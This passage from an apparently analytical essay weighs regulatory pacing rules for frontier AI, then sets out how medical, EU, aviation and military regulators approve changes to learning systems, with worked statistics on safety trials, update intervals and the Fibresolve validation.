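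Rivals may not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also cites Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's model would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, because their progress would slow too. A rule that bound every American company would keep a delay from putting one behind the others, but not from reducing their lead over Chinese developers.

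Power to halt research is also easy to misuse. A government could slow every company except a favoured one, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains more broadly in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. Clear legal criteria and court review could reduce the risk of favouritism, though a court case might last longer than a generation of models.

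President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, The Indian Express reports. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Nvidia would lose business in a slowdown because it sells the chips that AI companies train on, while Anthropic might gain from rules that hold back its competitors, but these interests don't determine who is right. The case for continuing at full speed is good if progress soon slows on its own or safety work can keep up, but the incidents of 2026 are evidence that safety work was already falling behind at OpenAI and Anthropic.

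### If the rate is wrong by a factor of three

An error of this size is plausible, given the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic. Suppose regulators expect a new frontier model every 26 weeks, but models arrive three times as often. With the eight-week evaluation, the version in use would then be unexamined 92% of the time, up from 31%. The table shows how some responses would fare.

| Response | At the expected pace | At three times that pace |
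|---|---|---|
| Risk report every six months | One new model per report | Three new models per report |
| Safeguards that take six months, begun when the threshold seems a year away | Ready six months early | Two months late |
| Evaluators with time for two models a year | Every model tested | One model in three tested |
| Full evaluation before any use | Every model tested before use | Every model tested before use, but with three times the work |
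| Limit on capability gains per year | Holds if the measure is sound | Holds if the measure is sound and developers take it often enough |

When progress is fast, rules that apply to each new model work better than rules tied to the calendar. A waiting period before each new model even has more effect as progress speeds up. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, adding 60 days to the half-year delay lowers the most that a lead can grow in a year from 2.25-fold to about 1.8-fold. If the loop takes only two months, the same wait lowers this limit from about 11-fold to 3.4-fold. Ordinary progress with the previous model would continue in both cases.

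A fixed wait also sets a minimum length for each round that uses a new model, so by Ord's theorem that loop cannot produce a vertical asymptote. The wait does not limit how much a single round can achieve, and developers could still improve the harness around an approved model while they wait. The rule would also need to cover large harness changes.

Overestimating the speed of progress causes less delay under a per-model rule than under a fixed ban on training. If new models arrive only every 78 weeks, a 60-day wait takes up about a ninth of each cycle, whereas a one-year ban would delay training by a full year however slow progress turned out to be.

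## Using learning systems where errors are costly

Hospitals, airlines and armed forces have little control over how fast AI develops, but they can decide which version of a system to use and when to replace it. Most safety rules are written for products that are finished when they go on sale. A system that keeps learning may soon differ from the version that passed the tests, but if it stops learning, it may become less accurate as its surroundings change.

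### Why approval assumes a fixed product

To get a medical device or an aircraft part approved, the maker submits a design and test results, and the regulator decides whether the product is safe enough for a stated use. The tests cover a few copies, but the results apply to every copy because the copies are alike. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on rules for changing medical AI, points out that traditional approval also assumes the product stays the same throughout its life.

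Ordinary machines also change, because parts wear out and makers alter designs. But engineers know what wear looks like, and somebody decides on each alteration. A learning system can change in ways that nobody decided on, and the change can reach every copy at once, whereas a worn brake affects only one car.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, we need enough clean trials that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all:

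(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 cases, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials and so not passing at the first attempt.

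Suppose hospitals use a system on 2,000 cases a week and soon learn whether each answer was right. A frozen version with no failures reaches 30,000 cases after 15 weeks. If the supplier updates the system every week, each version handles only 2,000 cases, which, even with no failures, supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 667.

After a year without failures, the hospitals would have 104,000 failure-free cases. These would show that the *average* failure rate of the 52 versions was below about 1 in 35,000, but one version could be much worse than the rest. A version that failed once in 667 cases would still have a 5% chance of getting through its week without a failure. The hospitals would also have no cases from next week's version. AI laboratories face the same difficulty when new models arrive before tests of the old ones finish.

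The trials must also resemble the cases the system will encounter. Suppose a system never fails on the kinds of cases in its tests, but a tenth of next year's cases are of a new kind, on which it fails once in 100. Its overall failure rate will be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, however many old cases it passed. Repeated trials on the same people also provide less evidence than independent trials. A hundred readings from each of 300 patients are worth fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because errors on readings from the same patient tend to occur together.

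Testing alone cannot practically show that the worst accidents are rare enough. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also rely on arguments from the design, such as showing that two separate systems would have to fail together to destroy the aircraft. Such arguments are hard to make about the inside of a neural network, and engineers may have to make them again each time the network changes.

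### How four fields handle change

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead get approval in advance for a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan: a list of intended changes, a method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps these parts.

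A plan may cover better accuracy, support for new types of scanner or better results for a particular group of patients, but the device must keep its intended use. FDA checks the plan, and the manufacturer then tests each change itself. FDA will consider plans in which software makes the updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

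Few AI devices have such plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two counts probably selected devices differently.

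The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a system that continues to learn may change without one if its provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Under Recital 128, other changes make it a new system if they alter its purpose or may affect whether it complies with the Act. Article 15 also requires limits on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a tool that sends few young patients for scans will find few tumours in young patients, and may learn that they rarely need scans.

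These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). Independent organisations assess most medical AI, while providers of many other high-risk systems will assess their own. Under current medical law, an update may require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues say the cost often leads manufacturers to sell frozen models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to that law. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds it unclear how the AI Act and the medical rules fit together for devices that keep learning.

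Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that a system works within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions in which the maker says it may operate. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA also lists performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers models that finish training before approval and excludes learning during operation. Any new version is a design change. EASA approves major changes, but approved design companies can approve minor ones themselves.

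EASA is turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to different parts of aviation.

The US military permits changes to autonomous weapons but requires new tests. Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, testers must check that a change has not weakened safety features or caused unintended behaviour. The directive sets no minimum number of trials. A weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Breaking Defense (2023) notes that the department can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military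 need".

The 2023 version of the directive also requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, links this new requirement to the rise of deep learning in his comments on the directive (2023). Neural networks are harder to retest than ordinary software because retraining can slightly alter the response to every input, while testers of ordinary software can often concentrate on the parts that programmers changed.

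| Field | What may change without new approval | Who checks the change | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan | The manufacturer, after FDA has reviewed the plan | Improvements nobody planned, and most new uses |
| EU high-risk AI | Changes that the provider determined in advance | The provider, with an independent body for some products | Open-ended learning |
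| European aviation | Nothing learned in operation; approved companies can clear minor design changes | EASA or an approved design company | Learning in operation, and the most autonomous systems |
| US autonomous weapons | Changes that do not make the weapon substantially different, after retesting | Military testers | A minimum amount of testing |

### One device, two improvements

FDA illustrates its scheme with an imaginary monitor for intensive care. The monitor reads a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Suppose it detects 90% of these episodes but gives too many false alarms. An update would go as follows:

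1. The manufacturer submits the monitor with a plan to retrain it on more data. To pass, a new version must give significantly fewer false alarms and detect at most 2 percentage points fewer episodes than the original.
2. FDA reviews the monitor and the plan together and authorises both.
3. The manufacturer collects new recordings, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and retrains the model.
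4. It tests the new version by the planned method. If the version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
5. If the version passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the label, informs users and watches for problems.

A version that detects 89.5% of episodes and gives a third fewer false alarms could be within the plan, provided there were enough test cases to rule out a larger drop in detection. The manufacturer would then not need to apply again.

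In FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves the alarm rates unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This could help patients more than fewer false alarms would, because doctors would have time to act. But the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must make a new submission before offering the feature. The requirement is reasonable because a doctor might treat a patient who is still well, and nobody has tested how often that would do harm.

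Change plans therefore suit predictable gains much better than discoveries. Even an improvement the manufacturer foresaw can fall outside a plan. In another FDA example, a company retrains software for setting ventilators as planned but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one it specified, so it needs a new submission.

An update to the medical software Fibresolve shows how much evidence a plan can produce. Fibresolve uses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

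Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The plan allowed the new version to be at most 10 percentage points worse at recognising the disease or at ruling it out.

| Result in 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
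| Other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed easily, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and we can work out from the totals that the new version was right about eight of them and the old one about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Among patients with well-preserved lungs, each version found only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

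The patients' data came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The comparison is fair because both versions were tested on the same cases, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform with today's scanners and patients. Some of the researchers also worked for the manufacturer.

Reusing the same 300 patients for later updates would create another problem. The uncertainty in the first row corresponds to a typical chance variation of about 2.6 points. If a company tried 20 useless changes and kept the one that scored best, that change would appear to improve detection by about 5 points through luck alone. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report only one planned change, so this problem applies to repeated updates and does not explain their result.

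If each update could lower detection by 3 points, five updates could lower it by 15. The FDA recommends comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, which prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

### The cost of freezing and the cost of updating

The simplest way to keep test results valid is to freeze the model. But patients, medical practice and equipment change, and Freyer and colleagues note that these changes gradually make a frozen model less accurate.

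Google Flu Trends estimated the amount of flu in the United States from what people searched for, using a model that Google had last revised in 2009. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Official figures that were already weeks old gave better estimates. Google had meanwhile changed its search engine in ways that probably affected what people searched for. Some of the error may have come from the original design rather than from later changes, but regular checks against the official figures would have exposed either fault.

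Updates can also do damage. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The programs themselves may have been no worse, but most would still have failed for a company that fed them straight into other software.

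*Updating in tested batches* is a compromise. Imagine a system that handles 10,000 cases a month. As its surroundings change, its error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, which adds 20 errors to each month's total, and an update removes this excess. Each update also has a 3% chance of a fault that causes 3,000 errors before anyone notices, or 90 errors on average. With T months between updates, the average number of extra errors a month is

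10T + 90/T

| Time between updates | Errors from decay | Errors from faulty updates | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 390 | 392 |
| 1 month | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 months | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 year | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| 2 years | 240 | 4 | 244 |

The best interval here is three months. If the surroundings changed four times as fast, it would be six weeks. Real systems are more complicated, because an update may not remove all the decay, and testing takes time and money. A retrained network may also forget cases it used to handle well, so the tests have to cover old skills as well as new ones. The damage from a bad update is the hardest number to estimate, particularly when the system is learning things nobody expected.

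*Learning within fixed bounds* lets a system adapt between batches. For example, an alarm's threshold could adjust itself between two values that the manufacturer has already tested. If the threshold has 21 possible values, the manufacturer can test them all. Six such settings have about 86 million combinations, and a neural network may have billions of weights. Bounds therefore work better on a few settings, or on the system's outputs, than on everything inside it. A separate program could reject any ventilator setting outside the range that a doctor has chosen, however the model arrived at it. The system cannot make improvements that lie outside the bounds, and it can still make mistakes within them. If each hospital's copy adapts separately, there is also less evidence about each version. Thirty hospitals with 30,000 clean cases between them may have only 1,000 for each version.

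*A parallel trial* runs the new version beside the old one while staff continue to act on the old version's answers. Reviewers can learn a lot by checking only the cases where the two disagree, which in the Fibresolve comparison would have meant 10 patients instead of 300. But they would miss errors that both versions make. The trial takes extra computing and staff time, and patients wait longer for any improvement. It also cannot show how staff will react to the new version. For example, nurses may begin to ignore a new alarm if it goes off more often, but they never hear it during the trial.

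*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version when something goes wrong. If rollback halved the damage from a faulty update, the best interval in the batch example would fall from three months to about two. But rollback works only after someone has noticed the fault, and it may not undo the damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. It withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The faulty file was not a learned model, but a learning system could also leave damage that rollback doesn't undo. For example, an agent may have sent messages or changed records that remain after its old version is restored. The old version may also have become less accurate while it was out of use, so it needs testing too.

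### Why general-purpose agents fit badly

The monitor and Fibresolve each have one main job, so their makers can define what counts as an error and collect cases to measure it. A general-purpose agent in a hospital might summarise records, order tests, answer patients and write software. Nobody can list all its tasks in advance, so nobody can set a pass mark for each. Even if a hospital settled on 50 tasks, showing that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts at each would take 1.5 million trials in total without a failure, and the hospital might have to repeat them for each version. For many of the tasks, there is also no quick way to check the result.

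FDA recommends that a change plan contain a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test. This leaves little room for an agent valued mainly for its ability to take on new work. Freyer and colleagues conclude that change plans do not accommodate open-ended adaptation. They mention systems that search databases such as PubMed, a collection of medical research. Even if its weights stay fixed, such a system can answer the same question differently from one day to the next because the database has changed.

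The company that sells a medical agent may not control the agent's model. Many such companies rent a model from an AI laboratory, which may replace it to improve a different use, such as programming. The change could help most of the laboratory's customers and still harm the medical company, as the change in GPT-4's formatting would have harmed anyone who automatically ran the code it generated. The company might not know what the laboratory changed, so it could hardly have described the change in a plan beforehand.

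A hospital can manage some of these problems by approving an agent for a few narrow tasks and blocking the rest through permissions that the model cannot alter. It can require a person to confirm any action that would be hard to reverse, although this takes staff time and people may approve too readily once the agent is usually right. It can also insist on a fixed version of the model, as long as the laboratory keeps that version available. When the laboratory withdraws it, the hospital must test the replacement before switching. At 2,000 cases a week, collecting 30,000 clean cases takes 15 weeks, so the hospital would need a contract that gives it access to both versions for at least that long.
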